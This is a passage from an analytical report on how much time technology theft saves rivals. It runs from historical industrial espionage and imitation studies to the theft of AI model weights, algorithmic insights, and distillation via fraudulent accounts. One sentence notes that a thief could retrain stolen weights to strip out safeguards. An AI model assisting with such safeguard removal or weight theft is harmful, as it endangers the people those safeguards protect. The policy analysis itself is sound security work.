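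Kawasaki did object when the Chinese manufacturer sought foreign patents on a faster train in 2011. It argued that the design rested on Kawasaki technology, which the contract allowed China to use only at home. The dispute was over where China could use technology it had bought. China had the trains in service four years after signing the contract, less time than ChangXin needed with Samsung's recipe. The comparison is loose, since trains and memory chips are very different products. Still, Kawasaki's engineers could answer questions and correct mistakes, as Soviet experts did at the better-performing Chinese steel plants. A firm working from stolen documents usually can't get that help from the people who wrote them.

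### What national loss estimates measure

Public debate often cites much larger numbers. Keith Alexander, a former director of the National Security Agency, warned that cyber espionage could lead to "the greatest transfer of wealth in history". In 2017 the Commission on the Theft of American Intellectual Property, a private American body, estimated that theft by all countries cost the United States $225 billion to $600 billion a year.

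Most of that range came from a single assumption, that stolen trade secrets cost the United States $180 billion to $540 billion. The commission based this on an estimate that such theft costs an advanced economy one to three percent of its output. The rest was counterfeit goods and pirated software. Counterfeits such as fake handbags add to the total but don't help anyone learn to make advanced products such as jet engines.

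The owner's loss also differs from the thief's gain. Sinovel's theft destroyed more than $1 billion of AMSC's market value but brought Sinovel's turbines forward by little or no time. A theft that cost the owner little could save a rival much more time if it removed the only obstacle holding the rival back.

The ChangXin case has the same problem on a smaller scale. Prosecutors estimated Samsung's lost sales in 2024 at 5 trillion won. According to Financial News, that figure reflects only the fall in the volume of DRAM exports, which can happen for many reasons. Even an exact figure for lost sales would reflect how much ChangXin sold, which depends on its factories and prices as well as on when it learned the process.

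### China's own account

The Chinese government denies that it steals commercial secrets. A foreign ministry spokesman called the case against Xu Yanjun a pure fabrication. In 2015 Xi Jinping and Barack Obama each promised that their governments would not support the online theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. The convictions of Xu and Sinovel make a blanket denial hard to accept, though Sinovel's conviction shows only what one company did.

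China's defenders have a better argument when they point to how much the country invests in its own technology. It spent more than 3.6 trillion yuan (about $500 billion) on research and development in 2024, and three national funds set up since 2014 to support the chip industry have raised almost 690 billion yuan. Justin Yifu Lin, a former chief economist of the World Bank, attributes China's growth to a latecomer's advantages combined with a capable state and market forces (*Justin Yifu Lin*, Pekingnology). A latecomer can gain those advantages by buying or licensing technology as well as by stealing it.

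Even ChangXin needed far more than Samsung's manufacturing process. Samsung had spent a little over $1 billion on the research that ChangXin avoided, while the planned investment in ChangXin's first site, in Hefei, was more than $20 billion, much of it from the local government. ChangXin's output has since grown eighteenfold in a few years, according to TechSpot. Theft cannot directly explain that growth, but without a process to run, the subsidies might have paid for idle factories, so the effects of theft and subsidies cannot be neatly separated.

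Theft also explains less of China's progress as Chinese products approach or pass the leader's. The designers of China's longest-range air-to-air missiles had no Western weapon of equal range in service to copy. They may have learned from stolen designs earlier in their careers, but they had to develop the additional range themselves.

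## How fast would rivals have learned without stealing?

A stolen secret helps a rival only until the rival would have learned the same thing another way. In American industry in the 1980s, rivals usually found out how a new product worked within about a year. Bringing out a competing product took much longer, on average about 70 percent as long as the original had taken.

### How soon rivals find out

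In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published the first systematic study of how quickly industrial information leaks to competitors, using data from 100 American firms. Rivals generally knew of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail what it was and how it worked within about a year of its development. *Information Leakage, Imitation, and the Patent System* (Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen, 2021) reports that the firms were a random sample of heavy spenders on research in 13 manufacturing industries, and that more than half of the decisions leaked in less than 18 months.

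The two periods start at different times. If a product takes four years to develop, rivals hear of the project in its second year and learn how the product works by the end of the fifth. A spy who copied the technical files at the end of the fourth year would therefore be about a year ahead of rivals who waited for the information to leak.

Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen put similar questions to firms in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, in a 2014 survey.

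| Time taken | Decision leaks to rivals (82 firms) | Rivals imitate after launch (97 firms) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 6 months | 10% | 11% |
| 6 to 12 months | 32% | 14% |
| 12 to 18 months | 28% | 31% |
| 18 months or more | 30% | 43% |
| Average | 15 months | 19 months |

The 15-month average is in the middle of Mansfield's range, although one might expect the spread of the internet since his study to have sped up leaks. But the Flemish firms had only 46 employees on average, and competitors may watch small firms less closely than the large spenders in Mansfield's sample.

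These averages also cover only firms that had a leak or an imitator and could say how long it took. Of the 423 firms in the main sample, 35 percent said no important research decision had ever leaked, and 54 percent said nobody had imitated them in the past ten years. An imitator waiting for a leak might therefore wait much longer than 15 months. But firms can report only the leaks they notice, and they may notice them late.

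Lags measured from citations are longer. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* finds that the most common lag before one firm cites another's work is 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. A citation appears only after the second firm has learned of an idea, used it and written up the result, so these lags include the time firms take to build on knowledge as well as to receive it.

### How long imitation takes

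In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, Mansfield describes a 1981 study of imitation he did with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner. They collected data on 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the north-eastern United States. Competitors had already imitated 34 of them. For the other 14, the innovating firm estimated what imitation would involve. The researchers included only legal imitation, and measured the time from the start of each imitator's research to the day its product went on sale.

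On average, imitation cost 65 percent as much as the original innovation and took 70 percent as long. Individual products varied widely. Only about half took between 40 and 100 percent as long to copy as to invent, and the rest took either less than 40 percent as long or longer than the original.

For about one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, even though the copies were no better than the originals. In many of these cases, the innovator had know-how that its patents did not disclose, gained from years of work on related products.

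The next table applies these ratios to a product that took five years to develop. The imitator's delay also depends on when it starts work.

| Imitation time as a share of innovation time | Imitator's work (years) | Delay if work starts 2 years before the original's launch | Delay if work starts at launch | Delay if work starts 1 year after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2 | 0 years | 2 years | 3 years |
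| 70% | 3.5 | 1.5 years | 3.5 years | 4.5 years |
| 100% | 5 | 3 years | 5 years | 6 years |

This imitator saves one year by stealing the details at launch instead of waiting for them to leak. Theft saves more only if the stolen material also shortens the work, for example by including test results or production settings that would never have leaked. The Flemish average of 19 months between launch and imitation suggests that many imitators start before the original is on sale, or that imitators mostly copy simple products.

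### Secrecy, patents and lead time

The research managers surveyed by Levin and colleagues also rated ways of protecting an innovation from competitors, again on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Protection | New processes | New products |
|---|---|---|
| Patents to prevent copying | 3.52 | 4.33 |
| Secrecy | 4.31 | 3.57 |
| Lead time | 5.11 | 5.41 |
| Moving quickly down the learning curve | 5.02 | 5.09 |
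| Sales and service | 4.55 | 5.59 |

The managers thought secrecy protected processes better than products, which competitors can buy and take apart. Theft should therefore save more time on processes, such as the Samsung recipe that ChangXin wanted.

The high ratings for lead time suggest that managers expected competitors to catch up and hoped to have moved on to newer products by then. Western chip makers had done this by the time Soviet copies of their chips appeared.

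Patents often did little to slow imitators. In the 1981 study, competitors imitated 60 percent of the successful patented products within four years of launch. Firms estimated that a patent typically raised the cost of imitation by 11 percent, or about 30 percent for prescription drugs. They thought patents had delayed the first imitator by no more than a few months for about half of the innovations, and by four years or more for about 15 percent. An imitator in a country that does not enforce foreign patents can avoid this delay without stealing secrets, since patents are public.

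Publishing a patent can also help imitators. Firms said two of the unpatented products in the 1981 study would have been quicker and cheaper to copy if patented, because the application would have revealed secret information. In the Flemish survey, however, firms with more patents for their size were less likely to report imitation and no more likely to report that their research decisions had leaked.

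Much information leaks through people. The Flemish firms with more outside consultants working on their research were more likely to report a leak. Von Hippel (1988) found in *The Sources of Innovation* that engineers at competing American steel mills regularly gave each other proprietary know-how when asked. Many Brazilian companies were reluctant to do research at all because rivals could hire away their key staff, according to interviews cited in Mansfield's *Unauthorized Use of Intellectual Property*.

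### Britain's ban on emigrating artisans

Britain tried to stop skilled workers from taking its technology abroad during the Industrial Revolution. Between 1695 and 1799, Parliament passed ten major laws against the emigration of artisans and the export of machinery, according to *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (Jeremy, 1973). A 1749 law made it a crime to entice any British manufacturing worker abroad. Parliament repealed many of these rules in 1824 and 1825 but kept controls on machinery exports until 1843.

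Americans still obtained the main British textile machines. The table counts from each machine's first British patent.

| Machine | British patent | Working machine in the United States | Years | Who brought it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning jenny | 1770 | Philadelphia, 1775 | 5 | Joseph Hague, an immigrant |
| Water frame | 1769 | Rhode Island, 1790 | 21 | Samuel Slater, an immigrant |
| Power loom | 1785 | Massachusetts, 1814 | 29 | Francis Cabot Lowell, an American visitor |

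The water frame, patented by Richard Arkwright, spun cotton continuously and ran on water power. Slater had learned to build and run such machines as an apprentice in a Derbyshire mill owned by Arkwright's former partner. He decided to emigrate after reading in a newspaper that Pennsylvania had rewarded a machine builder and was supporting a society to promote manufacturing. He sailed in 1789 without drawings and went to work for Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant whose spinning machines did not work properly. By December 1790 Slater had a mill running.

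Lowell, a Boston merchant, obtained the design of the power loom while visiting Britain in 1810 and 1811. Back in Massachusetts he worked with a skilled mechanic, Paul Moody, and they had a loom running in 1814.

The bans cannot explain most of these lags. The jenny crossed the Atlantic within five years, although recruiting artisans for work abroad was already illegal. It was small and one person could work it by hand, whereas the water frame needed a mill, a river and a large market for yarn. The American War of Independence also interrupted trade and immigration for eight years. Jeremy attributes the timing to market forces, technical limits and the efforts of governments and societies to help or hinder the transfer. The 29-year lag for the power loom is especially misleading, because the first British power looms worked badly and inventors spent decades improving them.

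The United States did not depend on Slater and Lowell alone. William Pollard of Philadelphia applied for an American patent on a version of the water frame in June 1790, six months before Slater's mill started. His machine seems to have had two pairs of rollers where Arkwright's had four, which would have limited how finely it could draw out the cotton. In the spring of 1814, a mill near Philadelphia looking for power looms learned of three local owners. One of the looms, Thomas Siddall's, had a safety device that a Scottish inventor had patented in 1796. Slater may have given Americans a good water frame a few years sooner than they would otherwise have had one. They would still have had power looms in 1814 without Lowell, though perhaps not his large and profitable factories.

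### Why the bans failed

In *Damming the Flood*, Jeremy (1977) concludes from government records that the bans became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce. Smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could even insure it, according to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a summary of his article. Many skilled workers also slipped out of the country and introduced British methods in continental Europe, according to Macmillan's *Agents of Industrialization*. One emigrant, Samuel Mearbeck, arrived in Boston with his cutlery tools. When customs officers asked how he had left England without swearing a false oath, he quoted a poem that blamed such oaths on whoever demanded them.

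The ban on emigration made sense because machines were at first of little use without people who understood them. In 1783 someone shipped a spinning mule, a newer British machine, to Philadelphia, but Joseph Hague, who had built the city's first jenny, could not put it together. Jeremy argues that a country needs an informed mechanic when a new technology first arrives, but that once local people have mastered it, drawings or sample machines are enough to pass on improvements.

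British engineers and manufacturers disagreed about what foreigners needed in order to copy British textile machines when a parliamentary committee reviewed the bans in 1824. Henry Maudslay and other London engineers thought the French needed only the drawings in encyclopaedias. Manufacturers from Manchester, Glasgow and Norfolk replied that a copyist needed a full-size machine, not just drawings or a model. William Fairbairn, a Manchester millwright, said the French had obtained English machines but failed to get them working. Jeremy suspects that Maudslay judged foreigners by his own exceptional skill. The London engineers had also built very little textile machinery, so the manufacturers were probably better judges.

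### Why military secrets may last longer

These surveys all cover commercial companies, and the textile machines were commercial too. Engineers in such industries change jobs and talk to suppliers and customers, and competitors can buy the products. A closed military programme blocks most of these channels. A weapons designer cannot easily move to an enemy's laboratory, and a rival cannot buy an atomic bomb to take it apart. Stealing a secret that would otherwise have been kept for ten years could save a rival far more than the year or so typical in industry, unless the rival could work it out independently.

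Rivals can often work out a technology without stealing it. Soviet physicists, for example, apparently found the two-stage hydrogen bomb on their own about three years after the Americans. That is much longer than Mansfield's average for a commercial product, but a spy who delivered the idea at once could have saved them no more than those three years.

Military programmes also reveal some facts quickly. The Americans did so by bombing Hiroshima and publishing the Smyth Report, but no one could learn from either how to run a plutonium plant.

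## What could be stolen from an AI company, and how much time would it save?

A rival could steal an AI company's trained models or its methods for making them. A stolen model would give the rival the company's current capability almost at once, but this advantage would probably last no more than about a year unless the model also sped up the rival's research. Stolen methods would take longer to put to use but could improve several generations of models. Nobody has measured how much time either kind of theft saves. An estimate has to start from how far behind the rival is, how much compute it has and how fast AI methods improve.

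### Model weights

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. A company stores them in a large file, and anyone with the file and enough compute can run the model. *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with Nevo, who led a 2024 report on protecting weights for RAND, an American research organisation. Nevo said that training OpenAI's GPT-4 had cost an estimated $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, without counting staff and infrastructure. Running a finished model usually cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A thief with the weights would pay to run the model but not to train it.

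The thief might still have to work out the model's architecture, or how the numbers fit together, because the file may not fully reveal it. Nevo considers this a small task compared with training a model. A participant in an online discussion, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be*, guessed that it could take anywhere from many months to millions of years of one person's work, depending on how unusual the design was. He noted that developers had trouble getting Google's Gemma model to work properly even with a published description. But he also thought that anyone who could steal the weights would very likely get part of the code too, which would make the architecture fairly easy to work out.

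Stolen weights can save a follower at most the time it would otherwise need to reach the leader's present capability, which is its forward-looking gap. For Chinese developers, scaling01 put that gap at nine to eleven months in 2026. Stealing a model that the leader had not yet released could save more time, because followers would be further behind it.

Suppose a company steals a model that it would have matched on its own in ten months. For those ten months it has a better model than it could have built. But its researchers learn little about building the next one, so they still need the full ten months to match the stolen model themselves, and after that the theft gives them no advantage. Chinese steel plants that received Soviet machines without training lost their lead in much the same way.

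Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that weights reveal a model's architecture but little else about how its developer does research. However, if the developer trained the model on internal documents, a thief might be able to learn some of the developer's methods by questioning the model. He also doubts that stolen weights would sell for much if models that anyone can download are only a couple of months behind.

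How quickly stolen weights lose their value depends on what the thief wants them for. A country that wants the most capable models for its economy will find an old one less useful each time a better one appears. Someone who wants to use a model to cause serious harm can still do so after better ones appear, and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Nevo said that stolen models might save an attacker years. That could be true for a country that cannot train such models, but it seems too high for Chinese companies that are less than a year behind.

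### Models that speed up research

Stealing a model's weights would save much more time if the model could do AI research. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, says stealing GPT-4 would not have helped China much without the methods behind it. He worried far more about a model that could automate AI research, because a country that stole one could use it to develop better models even if it had been far behind. Banerjee similarly imagines a thief who takes an unreleased model that makes research five times faster.

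How much time a stolen model saved would depend on how long the research has to wait for experiments and training runs, because the model would not make the chips run faster. The table assumes that the research programme would take 12 months without the stolen model, and that the model makes everything except the waiting five times faster.

| Share of the programme spent waiting for chips | Length with the stolen model (months) | Time saved (months) |
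|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 9.6 |
| Half | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Three-quarters | 9.6 | 2.4 |

If half of a year-long research programme is spent waiting for experiments, a stolen model that did the rest of the work instantly could save only six months. A good model might save more by planning better experiments, so that fewer were needed. But the leader would be using the same model, so the thief could finish its programme much sooner and still not catch up.

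### Why compute limits the gain

A thief needs compute to run copies of a stolen model and the experiments those copies suggest. China has much less compute than the United States. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia from satellite images of its cooling equipment. Cottier and Bye work for the research group Epoch AI, which measures compute in equivalents of the H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia.

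They estimated that Horinger had the computing power of 81,000 H100s, or about 7 percent of that of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If both sites used all their computing power to run the same model equally efficiently, Colossus 2 could run about 14 copies for every one at Horinger. Horinger's computing power could be as low as 36,000 H100s, which would raise the ratio to about 31, or as high as 141,000, which would lower it to about 8.

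Horinger is only one site, but Cottier and Bye found just two others in China likely to match or slightly exceed it. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026. At the performance Cottier and Bye assume, those chips have the computing power of about 690,000 H100s, roughly three-fifths that of Colossus 2 alone. This leaves out Huawei's older chips and any foreign chips that Chinese companies use. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates Huawei's total output of computing power at about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

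The gap between Huawei's Horinger site and the world's largest site may grow. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, about three-quarters more than it has now. The capacity of the world's largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that continued, it would more than quadruple by early 2028, and Horinger would have less than 3 percent of the largest site's capacity.

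A shortage of compute would matter less to a thief with a narrow purpose. An intelligence agency might need only a small share of one data centre to run as many copies of the stolen model as it could use. The shortage would matter most to a thief who wanted to serve millions of customers or automate a large research programme.

### Algorithmic insights

Algorithmic insights are techniques and design know-how that make AI models better or cheaper to build. They include ways of designing and training a model, improving it after its main training, and getting better or cheaper answers from the finished model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's earlier work on model weights to cover these insights, drawing on the views of 20 experts.

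A thief who steals an insight, rather than a finished model, still has to train a model with the new technique, which takes compute, data and skilled engineers. But the thief can use the technique again in later models. RAND's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anyone who had obtained this method before its inventors published it could have used it to improve every language model they trained.

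Insights are harder to guard than weights. A company can keep its weights on a few secure servers, but its insights are spread across code, documents and the memories of its staff. Some of the most valuable insights, such as the central idea of the transformer (the design behind modern language models), are also short enough to explain in a conversation. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, compares one kilobyte of important secrets with two terabytes of weights. It gives the difference as about a million times, but the correct figure is about two billion.

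Estimates differ on how many people have, or need, access to these secrets. Dean thought that about 1,000 employees of a leading American company had broad access to them, and expected about 2,000 to have it in 2026. Aschenbrenner thought that only dozens of people at a company needed the details of any one breakthrough, although more had to know the general idea. If he is right, a company could restrict the details to a small group without losing much. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protection against the most capable states to require isolated buildings, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel, all of which could slow research.

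Some insights are hard to copy. A complete system for training models can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, and its developers may have adapted it to chips the thief doesn't have. The thief's engineers would then have to rework and test what they had taken, as with stolen bomb plans and chip recipes.

An insight gives its owner an advantage until a better technique replaces it or rivals discover it themselves, which can take anywhere from weeks to years. AI companies used to publish much of their research, so rivals often learned of new techniques sooner than in the industries Mansfield studied. Aschenbrenner argued that leading companies had stopped publishing their advances, so stealing them would now save more time.

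### How much compute is an insight worth?

Effective compute is a company's compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. If a new method lets a company train an equally good model with a third of the chips, its effective compute triples.

From 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain in efficiency each year. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues still used this rate in 2026, but it comes from the period before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The pace since then could be quite different. Aschenbrenner assumed almost the same rate, about 3.2-fold a year, and expected further gains from techniques that make finished models more useful.

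If each year's worth of insights triples effective compute, two years' worth multiplies it by nine, so a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would need about 2.1 years' worth to make up the difference. This assumes that the leader lacks those insights. If they were stolen from the leader, the thief could match only what the leader could have done with its present compute and its methods of two years ago.

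The next table gives an example in which the follower's methods are two years behind.

| | Compute | Efficiency of methods | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader with its methods of two years ago | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Leader today | 100 | 9 | 900 |
| Follower without theft | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Follower with the leader's methods | 10 | 9 | 90 |

The theft multiplies the follower's effective compute by nine, but the leader still has ten times as much because it has more chips, and stealing methods doesn't change that. To overtake a leader with that advantage, the follower would need better methods than the leader has.

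The example also assumes that methods work equally well at smaller scale. If a year's improvements triple efficiency in the leader's largest training runs but raise it only 1.5-fold in runs a tenth the size, two years' worth would multiply the follower's effective compute by 2.25 instead of nine. The example further assumes that the follower can use all the methods on its own chips and data and has not already discovered any of them.

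A gain in effective compute can be converted into time saved if we know how fast the follower's effective compute would have grown anyway:

time saved in years = ln(gain from theft) / ln(yearly growth without theft)

If a follower triples its efficiency each year through its own and published research but cannot get more chips, its yearly growth factor is 3. If its compute also grows fivefold a year, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report for the training of leading models, the factor is 15.

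| Gain from stolen methods | Time saved if the follower's compute is fixed | Time saved if its compute grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 12 months | 5 months |
| 10 times | 25 months | 10 months |
| 100 times | 50 months | 20 months |

A follower with fast-growing compute saves less time because it would soon have reached the same level without the theft. Chinese developers probably fall between the two columns, since export controls limit their chip supply but don't stop it from growing.

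The Chinese company DeepSeek has shown that good methods can make up for some shortage of compute. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that its V3 and R1 models matched leading American models on several tests, reportedly with about a tenth of the compute and budget. DeepSeek said V3's final training run cost $5.6 million, but that figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and analysts estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. DeepSeek's success came partly from new methods and partly from distillation, training a model on another model's outputs.

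### The Google theft

The best-documented theft from an AI company was committed by Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. He took more than 2,000 pages of confidential files between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The files covered Google's specialised AI chips, its networking equipment, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer, but not model weights or training methods.

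While still working for Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese startup. He then began setting up his own company in China and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He resigned in December 2023, and prosecutors charged him about three months later.

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The FBI called it the first conviction for economic espionage related to AI. In August the judge overturned the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stand. The judge called the theft "ad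 hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

In October 2026, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities connected to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding was appealing his conviction by then, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

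Neither the prosecutors' account nor the reports of the ruling and the sanctions mention anyone building a working supercomputer from the files. Ding's company had little time to build one before his arrest, and it would have needed a manufacturer able to make chips like Google's. The memory-chip maker Fujian Jinhua had a factory and stolen secrets, but failed when it lost access to American equipment. Unless someone else used Ding's files, the theft probably saved Chinese AI developers little or no time.

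If the files had reached a company that already had many chips, they might have helped it run large training jobs more reliably, but they would have lost value as data centres grew. The largest data centre in August 2024 had the power of about 80,000 H100s, and Colossus 2 now has about 14 times as much. Google's files from 2022 and 2023 therefore describe systems built for a much smaller scale.

### How have the forecasts held up?

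Aschenbrenner wrote that stealing American methods would be worth at least as much to China as having ten times the compute, and possibly a hundred times. At the growth rates in the table above, that would save China between 10 months and about four years. He expected American companies to be years ahead if they could keep their secrets, but he predicted that they would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, between mid-2025 and mid-2026.

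That period has passed, but we can't tell whether the prediction came true, since a successful theft might remain secret. Ding had already taken the files when Aschenbrenner wrote the essay, which describes the case as probably "just the tip of the iceberg". Chinese models are months rather than years behind American ones, and Aschenbrenner would have expected a gap that small after a leak. But Chinese developers could also have stayed close through their own research, published methods and distillation.

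DeepSeek's first reasoning model suggests that some breakthroughs spread quickly without theft. Aschenbrenner expected the next major advance to come from techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and hoped that the United States could keep it from China. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train its first reasoning model, o1-preview, and DeepSeek released R1, which used the same general approach, about four months later. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reasoning models as an example of an idea that outsiders can easily notice and reproduce. Stealing such an idea on the day of release would save only a few months, but stealing it earlier would save more, because OpenAI had worked on its model before outsiders knew about it.

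Aschenbrenner also thought that leaked methods would matter more than American controls on chip exports. But Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote in November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, and named export controls as one of the pressures on their developers. This suggests that access to good methods has not made up for the shortage of compute. Aschenbrenner could still be right, since Chinese models might be further behind if their developers had worse methods.

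In the AI 2027 forecast, Dean expected China to stay about six months behind until early 2027, and then to steal the weights of the most advanced American model. That date has not arrived. His six-month figure was reasonable, since it falls between scaling01's estimates of the Chinese lag and of the forward-looking gap. Dean also reports that security specialists polled at workshops largely agreed on whether a state would steal a leading American model before 2030, and he took their answers as a sign that current protection was far too weak.

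In Dean's scenario, the theft matters mainly because the stolen model can speed up research. By December 2027, the leading American company's best model makes AI research a thousand times faster. At that speed, one month would produce as much progress as 83 years at the ordinary pace, so a follower without such a model could fall too far behind to catch up within weeks. But research could speed up a thousandfold only if almost none of it had to wait for chips. If even 1 percent of the work still had to proceed at its old pace, research as a whole could go no more than 100 times faster.

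## How much has copying American models helped Chinese AI developers so far?

Copying the outputs of American models has probably helped Chinese AI developers keep up, but nobody has a sound estimate of how many months it has saved them. Their best models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. Chinese developers have also done their own research, learned from published work and bought or smuggled chips, and the evidence does not separate the effect of copying from the effects of these other efforts.

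### How distillation works

A developer can distill a strong model without stealing its weights or methods. The developer sends questions or tasks to the strong model, called the teacher, and records its answers. It then discards the bad answers and trains its own model, the student, to produce the good ones. If the answers include the teacher's reasoning, the student also learns to solve similar problems step by step.

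The developer can also have the teacher mark the student's answers and use the marks as rewards in reinforcement learning, or have the teacher write practice tasks. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, describes both uses in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Strictly speaking, distillation requires access to the teacher itself and not just its answers, as scaling01 points out, but people now use the word for all these methods. The student's developer still needs a base model, chips and engineers, whereas someone who steals weights gets a finished model.

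AI companies routinely and lawfully distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Distilling another company's model is also lawful with its permission, but a customer who does it against the owner's terms of service breaks a contract. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it accuses Chinese companies of using fraudulent accounts to gain access.

In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese companies that had built their models on "theft", according to *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026). The word fits distillation less well than it fits Linwei Ding's taking of files from Google, because AI companies sell their models' answers. Fedasiuk thinks the government should punish the fraud but not ban distillation itself. He doubts that anyone could enforce a ban, since any customer can turn a model's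 answers into training data.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI combines the results of dozens of tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from the statistics of school exams. In its simplest version, each model has an ability *a*, each task has a difficulty *d*, and

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best predict all the results. The ECI adds a number for how sharply each test's scores rise with ability. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

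Analysts also use these scores to measure lags. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored about 152. The first American model to score higher seems to have been Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. It also found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. The difference between the two averages doesn't measure Chinese progress, because the second compares open models with closed ones and covers a much shorter period. An earlier Epoch AI comparison of open and closed models put the lag at three months, so by that measure it has grown slightly.

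Moonshot released its next flagship, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026, 37 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, lists scores of 163 for Fable 5 and 158 for Kimi K3. Both scores were two or three points lower in scaling01's July estimates. Scores change as more test results come in, which is one reason not to read much into a difference of a month.

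American models have improved quickly since then. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*), and by November Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). American models had reached 158 by April at the latest, so unless a newer Chinese model had beaten Kimi K3 by early November, the Chinese lag had grown to more than six months.

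All these lags measure the time between public releases. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. If American companies hold models back longer than Chinese ones do, the published lags are too short.

### Do private tests show a wider gap?

Developers can prepare their models for well-known tests, so results on tests the developers have not seen may be more reliable. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the best American models. On the tests DeepSeek chose, the model had appeared only about two months behind.

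| Test | Public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Yes | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |
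| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract puzzles) | Partly | 46% | 63% | 79% |

DeepSeek's model nearly matched Claude Opus 4.6 on three of the public tests but fell well short of it on the two that developers could not freely study. It also did badly on the public hacking test, so part of the wider gap on those two tests may come from the skills CAISI chose to test rather than from the secrecy of the questions.

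CAISI found a similar pattern in GLM-5.2, which another Chinese company, Z.ai, released in June 2026. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged the model about equal to GPT-5.2 of December 2025, a lag of six months. Z.ai had rated the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and that of Opus 4.8, both much newer than GPT-5.2. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 61 percent.

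Britain's AI Security Institute measured a smaller gap in hacking skills. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. At the other extreme, scaling01 calculated that Kimi K3 was less than two months behind on an index that gives most weight to short coding tasks and office-style work. The choice of tests can thus change the measured lag by half a year.

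### What American companies and agencies allege

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said they had concentrated on coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within a day. In June Anthropic made a similar accusation against operators connected to Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. The two disclosures together cover about 44.8 million exchanges and 49,000 accounts.

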